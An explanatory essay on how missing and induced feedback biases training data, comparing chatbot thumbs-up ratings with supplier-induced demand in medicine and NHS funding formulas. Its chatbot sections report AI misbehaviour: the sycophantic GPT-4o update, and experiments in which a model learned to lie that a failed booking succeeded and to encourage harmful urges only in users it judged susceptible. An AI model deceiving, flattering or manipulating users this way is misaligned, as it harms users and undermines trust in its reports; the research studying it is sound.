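Both quantities on the right are either 0 or 1. Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer, and action is 1 if the user is able or inclined to respond. The log contains a copy only if both are 1. The other three combinations look the same in the log: a user who liked the answer but had no reason to copy it, one who disliked it but would have copied a better answer, and one who disliked it and wouldn't have copied any answer.

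How much silence reveals depends on how often satisfied people act. If s is the share of users who are satisfied and p is the share of satisfied users who copy, then

P(satisfied, given no copy) = s(1 − p) / (1 − sp)

Wang and colleagues observe that people often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation. In the invented figures below, people are equally satisfied with both kinds of answer.

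| | Factual question | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied with the answer | 70% | 70% |
| Satisfied users who copy it | 90% | 5% |
| All users who copy it | 63% | 3.5% |
| Share satisfied among users who don't copy | 19% | 69% |

A user's silence, such as copying nothing from a response, is fairly good evidence that the answer to a factual question failed. It means almost nothing after an open-ended conversation, because users who copied nothing are about as likely to be satisfied as users in general. A developer who counts silence as dislike in both cases makes the same mistake as a health planner who assumes that everyone without a medical record is well.

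The error does the most damage when it affects some possible answers to a request more than others. A chatbot might give someone who is nervous about a hospital appointment either a list of questions to ask the doctor or an explanation of what will happen. She might copy the list to take with her but only read the explanation, even if she found the explanation more helpful. Training with a reward model that counts a lack of feedback as dislike would then lead the chatbot to write lists.

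Wang and colleagues propose a way to estimate preference and action separately. They tested it on data with known ratings by hiding some of the ratings according to rules they set, so their results don't show how often real users keep quiet about answers they like.

### What stays in the training data

Developers also discard records, sometimes unintentionally. Reading every conversation would take too long, so they use a language model to find the feedback. When Liu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on conversations they had labeled themselves, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A model probably misses polite or indirect complaints more often than blunt ones, which would favor users who complain bluntly.

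Researchers outside the AI companies depend on the few public collections of chatbot conversations. One of these, LMSYS, comes from a website where people compare chatbots, so many of its users were testing the systems instead of seeking help. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public collections lean toward casual use.

The feedback that remains can still be hard to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models to imitate praised answers and avoid criticized ones. On WildBench, a set of long, difficult requests, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. The other model improved a lot with WildChat feedback but barely changed with LMSYS feedback.

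Liu and colleagues then tried using the content of complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticized answer to address the user's objection, and the small models learned from the rewrites. Comparison copies learned from GPT-4o-mini's fresh answers to randomly chosen requests, without any feedback. The models trained on the rewrites did better in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of shorter questions, but worse in all four on WildBench. The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model less careful about following detailed instructions.

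A larger experiment at Meta was more successful by its own measure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a "Love" reaction, then used it alongside measures of helpfulness and safety to train a chatbot. In live tests, the chatbot received 28% more Love reactions. The reactions were clearly enough to learn from, even though the paper describes user feedback as sparse and sometimes adversarial. But the test measured the same kind of reaction used in training, so it provides little information about users who never react. A chatbot can also raise the count by encouraging people to react.

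### Paying people to answer

Developers can avoid many of these gaps in feedback by paying people to compare two answers. Paid comparisons are clearly better than logs in this respect, because a rater who must choose one answer before moving on can't skip the dull cases.

Comparison studies also have selection effects, including who stays in the study. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) paid people $12 an hour to decide which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed every attention check, and 404 of those completed the three sessions required for the analysis. Most comparison studies ask for fewer return visits, so they probably lose fewer participants.

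Requiring an answer also produces choices from people who have no firm view. Keswani and colleagues repeated six of the comparisons within and between sessions, and participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average. They were less consistent on comparisons they found harder. A single recorded choice doesn't show whether the rater was certain or nearly indifferent, but repeating the question can.

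Raters may also be poor judges of what someone else needed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* makes this objection to expert raters, whose written guidelines may not reflect ordinary users' priorities. OpenAI had a similar problem when it asked people to label 149 WildChat conversations for a study of ChatGPT use. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the labelers' agreement on the quality of the interaction was only 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

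Finally, feedback depends on which questions someone chooses to ask. In the kidney study, the researchers described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list and number of dependent children, so participants couldn't show that they cared about anything else. Chatbot developers often take requests from the logs of existing users, so even if raters answer every one, none will have come from someone who couldn't get the service.

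## When the supplier shapes the demand

Records of use can also overstate need. Patients usually rely on a doctor to tell them what treatment they need, and the doctor often earns money by providing it. If the doctor recommends more treatment than a patient who understood the options would want, the extra treatment looks like need in the records. Training a chatbot on its users' approval carries a similar risk, because the chatbot's answers influence what users approve of.

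### Hospital beds and supplier-induced demand

In 1961 the American health researcher Milton Roemer observed that areas with more hospital beds per person also used more days of hospital care per person. This pattern became known as Roemer's law, summarized as "a bed built is a bed filled", at least where insurance pays. Planners have used it to justify limits on hospital construction. But *Bed availability and hospital utilization* (Ginsburg, 1983) reports that estimates of the effect ranged from zero to a one-to-one relationship.

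Starting in Vermont in the 1970s, the American doctor John Wennberg compared how often people in small neighboring areas had common operations such as tonsillectomies. The rates differed widely, though the residents seemed about equally healthy. Wennberg later sorted care into types. The educational website Living Economics describes two of them: effective care, which clinical evidence shows to be necessary, and preference-sensitive care, such as breast cancer surgery, where the choice involves serious trade-offs for the patient. He called a third type supply-sensitive care, which includes specialist visits and hospital stays for chronic illness. Doctors have little evidence about the right amount of this care and tend to use whatever capacity is available.

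Supplier-induced demand is a stronger claim than supply-sensitive care, which can arise without any self-interest on the doctor's part. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) quotes the standard definition, under which a doctor induces demand by steering a patient's demand away from what the doctor believes is best for the patient. Persuading a reluctant patient to accept a useful treatment therefore doesn't count. The Incidental Economist's *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care* points out that showing doctors decide how much care patients get isn't enough either, because a doctor may be deciding on the patient's behalf.

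### Testing whether doctors create demand

Early tests compared places with more and fewer doctors. In 1978 the economist Victor Fuchs estimated that 10% more surgeons per person led to 3% more operations. A later study of smaller areas estimated the increase at 1.3% for elective surgery.

There are two serious objections to reading these results as induced demand. Doctors may settle where people want more care, so supply follows demand. More doctors also mean shorter waits and journeys, so patients may be getting operations they already wanted. If so, the extra operations reflect need that did not show up in earlier records. The place effects in studies of patients who move are ambiguous in the same way.

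Fuchs tried to address the first objection by using features of an area that attract surgeons but shouldn't affect illness, such as hotel receipts. In 1994 David Dranove and Paul Wehner applied a similar method to obstetricians and found that a larger supply of them appeared to cause more births. Since obstetricians have no control over how many women become pregnant, the method was probably picking up differences in demand.

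Better tests use cases where doctors' earnings change but patients' health and access stay much the same. When American birth rates fell between 1970 and 1982, obstetricians performed more Cesarean sections, which paid better than vaginal deliveries, and replaced about 10% of their income this way. Shorter waits are an unlikely explanation, because the women were going to give birth anyway. In 1990 Medicare cut its fees for chest surgeons, and they responded by operating more on both Medicare and privately insured patients. On average they recovered 70% of the income they had lost, and those who had lost the most increased their operations the most.

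A more recent test comes from China, where hospitals had a reason to prescribe more drugs because they sold them at a markup, until the government abolished it. *Physician-Induced Demand: Evidence from China's Drug Price Zero-Markup Policy* found that drug spending per admission fell by 47%, but that spending on other services rose by almost as much. Readmission rates, a rough measure of quality, barely changed. An analyst who inferred patients' needs from their hospital bills would have wrongly concluded that they now needed far fewer drugs and far more of other services.

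Researchers have also tested whether well-informed patients get less care. In another Chinese study, actors posing as patients visited doctors who profited from prescribing. Those who gave no sign of knowing when drugs were appropriate received prescriptions 25% more often. As Johnson notes, the doctors may have taken the informed patients' remarks as a request for fewer drugs. Comparisons of doctors' families with other people give conflicting results. American doctors' families had at least as much surgery as other professional families, but in a Swiss survey, the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their relatives to have had one of seven major operations.

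Some early researchers doubted that anyone could measure induced demand. A statistical test by Green, in *Physician-Induced Demand for Medical Care*, failed to reject the hypothesis that there was none, and he compared the search for such effects to tracking the abominable snowman. The later evidence is much stronger. Johnson concludes that it supports induced demand as one influence on the quantity of care, but that the overall importance of induced demand is unknown and probably varies by specialty, patient and payment system.

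The way doctors are paid can also reduce how much care patients use. Doctors who receive a fixed sum per patient spend less time with each one and provide less care, so the same illness can produce a shorter record under one contract than under another.

### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

Like patients, a chatbot's users often ask about things they can't easily judge for themselves. A confident or flattering answer may please them more than a correct one. This can become a problem without any motive, because training makes a chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned approval before.

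On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several reward signals and that this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

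OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured approval, and training had just pushed the model toward answers that win it.

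The episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times report by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, investigates the episode. The Decoder summarizes the Times's reporting in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. According to that summary, one version of the update won the user trials because people came back more often, although the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag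 sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, the company gave more weight to users' behavior than to its testers' doubts.

### Evidence from other chatbots

Meta has since described similar problems with chatbots that it deliberately trains to be engaging. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 versions of a model for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained smaller models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-ups, but chose not to use these predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

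Users often skip rating a clarifying question and then give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so predictions based on these ratings favor long answers over asking what the user meant. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or saying good night, so a model trained on those ratings learns to favor flattery.

Even a reward model based on paid annotators' comparisons can mislead developers if they optimize too heavily for its scores. When Meta tested its twelfth version, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, yet users became less engaged. Nie and colleagues now treat any figure above 65% as a warning. This protects engagement, Meta's goal, but it doesn't show whether the extra engagement was good for users.

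In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or values, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

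Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, telling Claude things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before they sent the message would still count as approval. But most conversations in the study show only a potential for harm, and people who rate answers aren't typical of all users. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which would make them a more accurate record of what users want.

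### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on what happens when training rewards this kind of approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers positively or negatively. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

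In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool always failed. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error. They couldn't see the tool, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

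The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when that information didn't describe them as gullible. An average over all users would hardly reveal this fault, and the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

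Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to talk users out of traveling instead of lying to them. The filtering model was less likely to flag this as harmful.

These experiments show that training can produce manipulation, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and the language models used as simulated users may not rate answers as people do. The researchers reply that only a small minority of real users would need to rate answers as the models did for the problem to arise. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied make that more plausible, though Claude's training differs from the training in these experiments.

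### Engagement that users regret

People can also act against their own wishes without anyone deceiving them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. After each item, such as a post or video, the impulsive side carries on to the next with probability p, whatever the deliberate side wants. Otherwise the deliberate side decides. It remains interested after each item with probability q, and once it loses interest it gets no further benefit. If v is the average value of an item while interest lasts and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, then

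expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the period when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time they spend trying to leave. The user stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. The table gives examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
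|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as users will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have sessions of the same length, but one user gains nothing and the other gains 10. A platform that sees only session length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how tempting its content is, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. If the platform makes its content any more tempting, the user quits and engagement falls to zero.

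The platform in this model tries only to make its users happy, so its error comes from misinterpreting their behavior. Engagement and benefit can still rise together up to a point if tempting content is also more enjoyable. But the results depend on treating a person's deliberate side as their real preferences. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and no record of behavior could confirm it.

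The same difficulty affects OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. If the company measured satisfaction by how often people return, it could still mistake habit for benefit.

### Learning from doctors who overrule an AI

A similar problem arises in medicine when software learns from doctors' reactions. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta et al., 2026) proposes training clinical AI on the occasions when doctors override its advice. Overrides are common; a review cited in the paper found that clinicians override 46% to 96% of medication alerts. An override shows that the doctor preferred one action to another, much like a rater's choice between two chatbot answers, and the patient's later health can help show whether the doctor was right.

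In Singh and colleagues' main example, an AI advises a primary care doctor to start a patient with heart failure on a drug that reduces hospital admissions. The doctor refers the patient to a heart specialist instead. Under fee-for-service payment, the referral generates another billable visit, and nobody loses money if treatment starts later. A reward model trained on many such overrides would learn to recommend referrals. Singh and colleagues argue that it would be tracking billable encounters rather than patients' health.

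The paper favors collecting the data where payment depends on results. One program from the agency that runs Medicare, for example, pays if a patient reaches a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within a year. The paper suggests that payment affects care slowly, by influencing which skills doctors develop and whether clinics hire pharmacists or set up ways to monitor new drugs. It doesn't claim that doctors check each patient's insurance before deciding what to do.

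Payment isn't the only reason for a misleading override. A doctor may agree with the advice but never have prescribed the drug. If 35 of 50 doctors refer patients for this reason, a simple reward model will stop recommending a good treatment. Singh and colleagues therefore replace the fixed rationality parameter in the Boltzmann model with

β = β₀ + β₁κ

where κ is the doctor's estimated skill in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1, and β₀ and β₁ are positive numbers. Decisions by more skilled doctors then have more influence on the reward. But the system estimates skill partly from how well a doctor's decisions match the reward model, which is circular. The proposed safeguard is to check the finished model against patients' outcomes, and this requires separating the effect of a treatment from everything else that happened to the patient.

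Singh and colleagues propose a framework but give no results comparing reward models trained under different payment systems, and their override rates are illustrative. They say validation is underway. They work at the company Altitude and developed the framework from a live deployment under outcome-based contracts. Research on induced demand supports their premise that payment affects treatment, but paying for results could also distort the data. A clinic paid only when patients reach a target has little financial reason to help those who would improve but still miss it.

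### Why the order of corrections matters

The same referral can reflect either error. A doctor may refer patients because they can't prescribe the drug and so can't follow the advice themselves, or may do it for the fee, which creates extra use. Treating both cases as missing access would lead to the wrong correction for the second.

The usual correction for under-recording gives each recorded case more weight where people are less likely to get care. The example below adds a third district to the earlier pair. Each district has 1,000 ill people, but doctors in the third have also persuaded 200 healthy people to have unnecessary treatment.

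| District | Share of ill people treated | Ill people treated | Healthy people treated | Total recorded | Recorded total ÷ share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 800 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Second | 40% | 400 | 0 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Third | 40% | 400 | 200 | 600 | 1,500 |

The correction gives the right answer for the first two districts. In the third, it counts 200 unnecessarily treated patients as 500 people in need and makes the district look 50% needier than the others. A ministry that paid for care on this basis would reward the doctors who had created the extra demand. The ministry should remove the unnecessary cases before adjusting for the missing ones.

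The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Suppose 10% of satisfied users give a thumbs-up, so a developer counts each thumbs-up as ten satisfied users. If flattery wins 30 thumbs-ups from users the answer didn't help, the developer will overcount satisfied users by 300. If flattery only made satisfied users more likely to respond, the developer could correct for it by measuring their new response rate, but that correction fails when flattery also wins approval from users the answer didn't help.

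Telling the two errors apart requires changing one thing at a time. Cutting doctors' fees changes their incentives but not how ill their patients are, while opening a clinic in a remote area mainly changes access. A chatbot developer could make the rating button easier to find for a random group of users and see how much approval usually goes unrecorded. The developer could give a second group the same advice in a more flattering tone, then ask everyone a week later whether the advice had helped. If the flattering version got more thumbs-ups but helped no more people, the extra approval should not count toward the reward.

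## Holding supply constant in a regression

To make the correction in the three-district example, the ministry had to know what share of ill people each district treated. Governments rarely know this, so the English NHS uses a method that doesn't require it. Analysts use past records to estimate how much the supply of care affects spending, then predict what each person would cost if supply were the same everywhere.

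Health planners call this the utilization approach. The NHS has allocated money by weighted formulas since 1976, and since 2011 it has used individual patients' records where available. In their 2026 work on unmet need, Barr and colleagues count seven formulas, which together cover about 66% of NHS spending in England. The largest, for general and acute hospital care, covers about half of the money that local areas receive by formula.

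Other countries have the same problem. Rice and Smith's *Approaches to Capitation and Risk Adjustment in Health Care* surveyed funding methods in 19 countries in 1999 and found two fundamental difficulties. Governments lacked suitable data, and they struggled to separate the effects of need on use from those of supply.

### From cost to need in two stages

Gravelle, Sutton and colleagues (2003) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Modelling supply and demand influences on the use of health care*. Use depends on demand and supply, and need is an important part of demand. If analysts can account for supply, they can see which characteristics affect demand, then decide which of those count as need. Gravelle and colleagues applied this approach to hospital admissions in 8,414 small areas of England. After accounting for waiting times, distance, hospital capacity and private care, they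 found that higher mortality, more self-reported illness, less education and lower incomes all raised the use of care.

The main formulas now apply the same idea to individuals, as Urwin, Anselmi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adjusting the risk-adjustment*. Stage one is a regression of each person's annual cost on measures of need and supply. In simplified form,

cost = a + b × need + c × supply + area effect + error

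"Need" covers many variables, including age, sex, neighborhood characteristics, and 152 groups of diagnoses that hospitals recorded in the previous two years. "Supply" includes waiting times and the distance to the nearest hospital. The area effect absorbs any remaining difference in average spending between the local NHS bodies that hold the budgets. Analysts choose a, b, c and the area effects to fit the records as closely as possible.

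In stage two, they keep each person's need variables but give everyone the national average for supply and for the area effect:

predicted need = a + b × need + c × average supply + average area effect

The last two terms are now the same for everybody, so only the need variables can make one person's prediction higher than another's. Adding up the predictions in each area gives its share of national need, which largely determines its target share of the budget.

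Suppose stage one finds that a person costs £100, plus £300 for each chronic condition, minus £2 for each mile to the nearest hospital. Two people with two conditions each, living 5 and 55 miles away, have expected costs of £690 and £590. If the average distance is 10 miles, stage two gives both of them £680.

Adding distance to a model of spending can make it worse at predicting illness, as the earlier example of two patients with equal past costs showed. But leaving distance out understates the effect of illness on spending when ill people tend to live in poorly supplied places. Suppose illness adds £300 to a person's spending and living in a remote area subtracts £100. If three quarters of ill people but only a quarter of healthy people live in remote areas, a regression without distance will give an estimate of only £250 for illness. Including distance in stage one gives the right figure,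 and holding distance constant in stage two keeps remoteness from lowering anyone's predicted need.

The regression is deliberately simple. *Modelling Individual Patient Hospital Expenditure for GP Budgets* found that an ordinary linear regression of costs in pounds predicted spending by general practices better than more complicated models did. Statisticians would usually try something more complicated with such data, because most people have no hospital costs in a given year and a few have enormous ones.

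The approach works well in the original two districts if analysts know who is ill. Assume the districts have equal populations and treating a patient costs £1,000. Since 80% of ill people in the first district get care and 40% in the second, an ill person costs £800 on average in the first and £400 in the second. The regression estimates that illness adds about £600 and applies that figure to both. This is far below the £1,000 cost of treatment, but the districts get equal budgets, as they should. A formula can understate need and still divide a fixed budget correctly if it understates need by the same proportion everywhere.

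### Sterilization

Regressions often produce results that make little sense as measures of need. In the English data, people in some minority ethnic groups use less hospital care than white people with the same recorded characteristics. If this were taken to mean that they need less care, areas where many of them live would receive less money.

NHS analysts think such results indicate unmet need, so they set those coefficients to zero in stage two, a step called sterilization. They keep ethnicity in the stage-one regression for the same reason they keep distance there. If they removed it, its effect would shift onto variables that vary with ethnicity, such as neighborhood deprivation.

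Choosing which coefficients to sterilize requires judgment. Gravelle and colleagues say analysts identify need variables by "a combination of judgement and further analysis". They found evidence of unequal treatment by ethnicity and employment and proposed a way to reduce its effect on the formula. But a regression can't show whether a group uses less care because it is healthier, because it wants less, or because it can't get what it needs. Sterilization is right in the last case. If the group is healthier in ways the data miss, sterilization overfunds the areas where the group lives.

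Zero is also an arbitrary stopping point. If a group costs £50 less than others but ought to cost £80 more, sterilization closes only £50 of the £130 gap. More importantly, analysts look for coefficients with a surprising sign, so they won't notice one that has the expected sign but is too small. If proper care for diabetes would cost £500 a year but the average patient receives £350 worth, a coefficient of £350 will look sensible, and the formula will underpay every area with many diabetic patients. Barr and colleagues give a similar example, in which patients with diabetes underuse care while patients with cancer overuse it.

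This problem comes from relying on average practice. Van de Poel and colleagues criticized studies of inequity for assuming that the health system gets care right on average, and the utilization approach makes nearly the same assumption. Holding supply constant corrects for differences between well-supplied and poorly supplied places, but not for the undertreatment of patients whom doctors undertreat everywhere.

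### When supply follows need

Stage two removes everything that stage one attributes to supply, including any part that reflects need. Supply can reflect need because governments and doctors don't place hospitals at random. *Regional variation in prescription drug spending*, a Swedish study of people who moved between regions, points out that a region may have many health care providers because its residents have long needed a lot of care.

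A former mining town might have lung disease that is common but poorly recorded, and a local hospital that has built up a large chest unit over the years. The town spends more than its recorded illness would predict, and it has more specialists than average. The regression will attribute some of the extra spending to the specialists, or to the area effect, and stage two will remove it. The formula would then cut the town's budget because earlier planners had responded to its need.

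The area effects make this more likely. They are a useful safeguard because they ensure that analysts estimate the cost of each illness by comparing people within the same area. But they also require the strong assumption that supply causes any difference in average spending between areas that the need variables don't explain. The validity of that assumption depends on how completely the records describe people's health.

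### Diagnoses recorded only when people get care

The formula measures illness mainly through diagnoses. A hospital can record a diagnosis only if the patient comes in, and in the extreme case this undoes the whole correction.

Now suppose that analysts in the two-district example can identify ill people only from treatment records. The records list 800 ill people in the first district and 400 in the second, each treated at a cost of £1,000. A regression fits these data perfectly, with a coefficient of £1,000 on illness and zero on district, so stage two has no supply effect to remove. The formula gives the first district two thirds of the budget, the same share it would get without any correction for access.

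Most of the evidence that diagnoses depend on where patients live comes from American Medicare. In 2010 Song and colleagues reported that patients' recorded health changed abruptly when they moved to a region with higher or lower spending. Finkelstein and colleagues had to correct for the same effect in their study of movers.

They also worked out the probable reason recorded health changes after a move. Doctors in high-use regions might discover more illness, or they might record known illnesses more often. If discovery were the main reason, moving to a high-use region should add diagnoses, but moving away should not remove nearly as many, since patients would still know about the illnesses already found. But recorded illness fell after moves to low-use regions about as much as it rose after moves to high-use regions. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from how often doctors enter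 a diagnosis on a bill.

This bias can be large enough to change a study's conclusions. *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment* compared American regions by how often physicians visited patients. After adjustment for age, sex and race, spending in the top fifth of regions was more than 30% higher than in the bottom fifth. Adjusting for recorded illness with a standard index cut the gap to 12%, apparently because patients in high-visit regions were sicker. When the researchers corrected the index for the number of visits, the gap rose back above 30%.

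English hospitals have different payment rules, so the American figures may not apply to them. But the English formula has a similar weakness because its diagnoses come from hospital records. An area where people struggle to get into a hospital will have fewer recorded diagnoses, and holding supply constant in stage two won't restore the missing ones.

### Learning from the areas that respond best to need

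Barr and colleagues propose several fixes. One addresses the reliance on average practice by estimating the cost of each illness only in areas that seem to direct money to the people who need it most. Researchers in Scotland tried a version of this with regional data in 2000, and Urwin and colleagues developed it for individual records.

They first calculate everyone's predicted need with the existing formula and rank the whole population from 0 (lowest need) to 1 (highest need). For each person, they subtract predicted need from actual spending. Then, within each area, they fit a straight line relating this difference to rank. The slope is the area's responsiveness. For example, if an area spends £50 more than predicted on people with the lowest need and £200 less than predicted on people with the highest, its responsiveness is −£250.

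For general and acute care, responsiveness ranged from −£453 to +£558. Urwin and colleagues reran stage one without the areas with below-average responsiveness and applied the new coefficients to the whole country. Predicted need for the neediest tenth of people rose by £163 a year (7%) for acute hospital care and by £79 (27%) for mental health care.

The obvious objection is that the measure of need comes from the formula the researchers want to repair. Barr and colleagues reply that the method only has to rank people correctly within each area, even if it gets the amounts wrong. This is a fair answer when the formula understates everybody's need to a similar degree, but it is less convincing for groups that doctors undertreat nearly everywhere. The formula would rank such a group too low, so an area that gave it proper care would seem to be spending too much on people with little need.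 The area would get a low responsiveness score, and the researchers might throw out the data they most needed.

Evidence that responsive areas provide better care is modest. Areas with more responsive mental health spending had fewer suicides, and responsive areas tended to do better on several other measures, such as avoidable deaths. But most of these associations weren't statistically significant, and more responsive areas also had longer waiting lists.

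The results depend on how many areas analysts drop. London would gain acute funding if they dropped the least responsive 5% or 10%, but lose it if they dropped 25%. Barr and colleagues consider the method ready for use and recommend dropping between 10% and 25%, a range that includes both outcomes for London. At 25%, estimated acute need changes by no more than about 2% when areas are grouped by age and deprivation. The changes for mental health range from −9% to +6% and mostly benefit deprived areas.

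### Following people who move within England

A second method separates need from supply by following people who move, as the American and Norwegian studies did. Urwin also led a 2025 study of this kind, *Are geographic variations in secondary hospital expenditure caused by supply and demand factors?*, which Barr and colleagues summarize.

The researchers had hospital records from 2010 to 2018 for 57 million patients, of whom 11% had lived in at least two areas. They modeled each patient's annual hospital cost as

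cost = person effect + area effect + adjustments for age, recent diagnoses and year

The person effect covers any lasting need that is missing from the records. If the miners in the earlier example had uncoded lung disease, their costs would stay high after they moved, and the model would no longer attribute those costs to local supply. In principle, the area effects from this model are a better estimate of how much supply adds to spending in each place.

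The researchers didn't know where people lived in years when they used no hospital care, so they assumed that people stayed in the area where a hospital had last seen them until a hospital saw them somewhere else. To check this, they repeated the analysis using only the years in which people used a hospital. The table shows how far each region's cost per person differed from the national average, after allowing for need.

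| Region | Including years without hospital use | Only years with hospital use |
|---|---|---|
| North West | +£26 (+5.6%) | +£36 (+3.4%) |
| South East | −£16 (−3.4%) | −£26 (−2.4%) |
| South West | No difference | −£33 (−3.1%) |
| London | −£16 (−3.4%) | +£17 (+1.6%) |

London changes from a low-use region to a high-use one. Barr and colleagues suspect this is because healthy people move in and out of the city. If a man visits a London hospital in 2012, moves to Leeds in 2013 and stays well until 2017, the data place him in London, with no costs, for four years that he spent in Leeds. This makes London look cheaper than it is. Someone who moves to London and stays healthy has the opposite effect.

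Leaving out the years without hospital use isn't a good solution either. Those years include people who needed a hospital and couldn't get to one, so excluding them makes it impossible to detect barriers that keep people out altogether. It is better to link the hospital data to general practice registrations, which record where people live whether or not they are ill. Barr and colleagues recommend doing this, and checking that the results are stable, before the NHS adopts the method.

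Other weaknesses would remain even with perfect address data. A person effect can't capture an illness that begins around the time of a move. Some patients also take an agreed package of care with them, which would make differences in supply look smaller than they are. The model also still adjusts for recent diagnoses, so if English hospitals with more capacity record more illness, as American doctors in high-use regions do, part of the supply effect will again be counted as need.

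### Adding diagnoses from general practice

The simplest fix is to use better records of illness. The current acute formula counts a diagnosis only if a hospital recorded it in the previous two years. Researchers linked hospital and general practice records for 12.8 million patients and found that 78% of diagnoses appeared only in the general practice records.

General practice is a good source of data on need because rich and poor people with equal need differ less in their visits to general practitioners than in their visits to specialists. Suppose general practitioners have diagnosed 900 of the 1,000 ill people in the first district and 800 of the 1,000 in the second. Adding these diagnoses to the regression lowers the first district's share of the budget from 67% to about 53%, close to the correct 50%.

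In the real data, adding the diagnoses moved estimated need away from London and toward the North East and Yorkshire. Estimated need also moved toward older people in deprived areas and younger people in affluent ones. The size of the change depends on how analysts add the information. Estimated need in Yorkshire and the Humber rises by 5.0% if general practice diagnoses replace the hospital ones, but by only 1.7% if the formula counts the two sources separately. Barr and colleagues studied 205 conditions, and a separate variable for every combination of sources would add 820 variables to the model, so analysts will have to choose a simpler version.

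The NHS can't yet use this method because it lacks linked records for the whole country. The method also misses people who have never told a doctor about their symptoms. Barr and colleagues propose a separate adjustment for undiagnosed illness, but they don't consider it ready for use.

### Display position as an input

Search engines and recommenders use almost the same two-stage method to correct for where an item appeared on the page. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyze the most common version, called a two-tower model. One part, or "tower", gives each item a relevance score based on its content and the user's query. The other estimates the effect of its position. The model combines them as

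P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(position effect + relevance score))

Developers train both towers on past clicks, but the system uses only the relevance score to rank results for new users. Dropping the position effect is equivalent to giving every item the same position, just as the NHS formula assigns everyone the average supply.

Suppose the position effect is 0 for the top result and −0.69 for the second. Then 50% of users will click an item with a relevance score of 0 when it is at the top, and 33% will when it is second. If the training data contain the item in both places, the model can fit the same relevance score in each and use the position effect to account for the difference in clicks.

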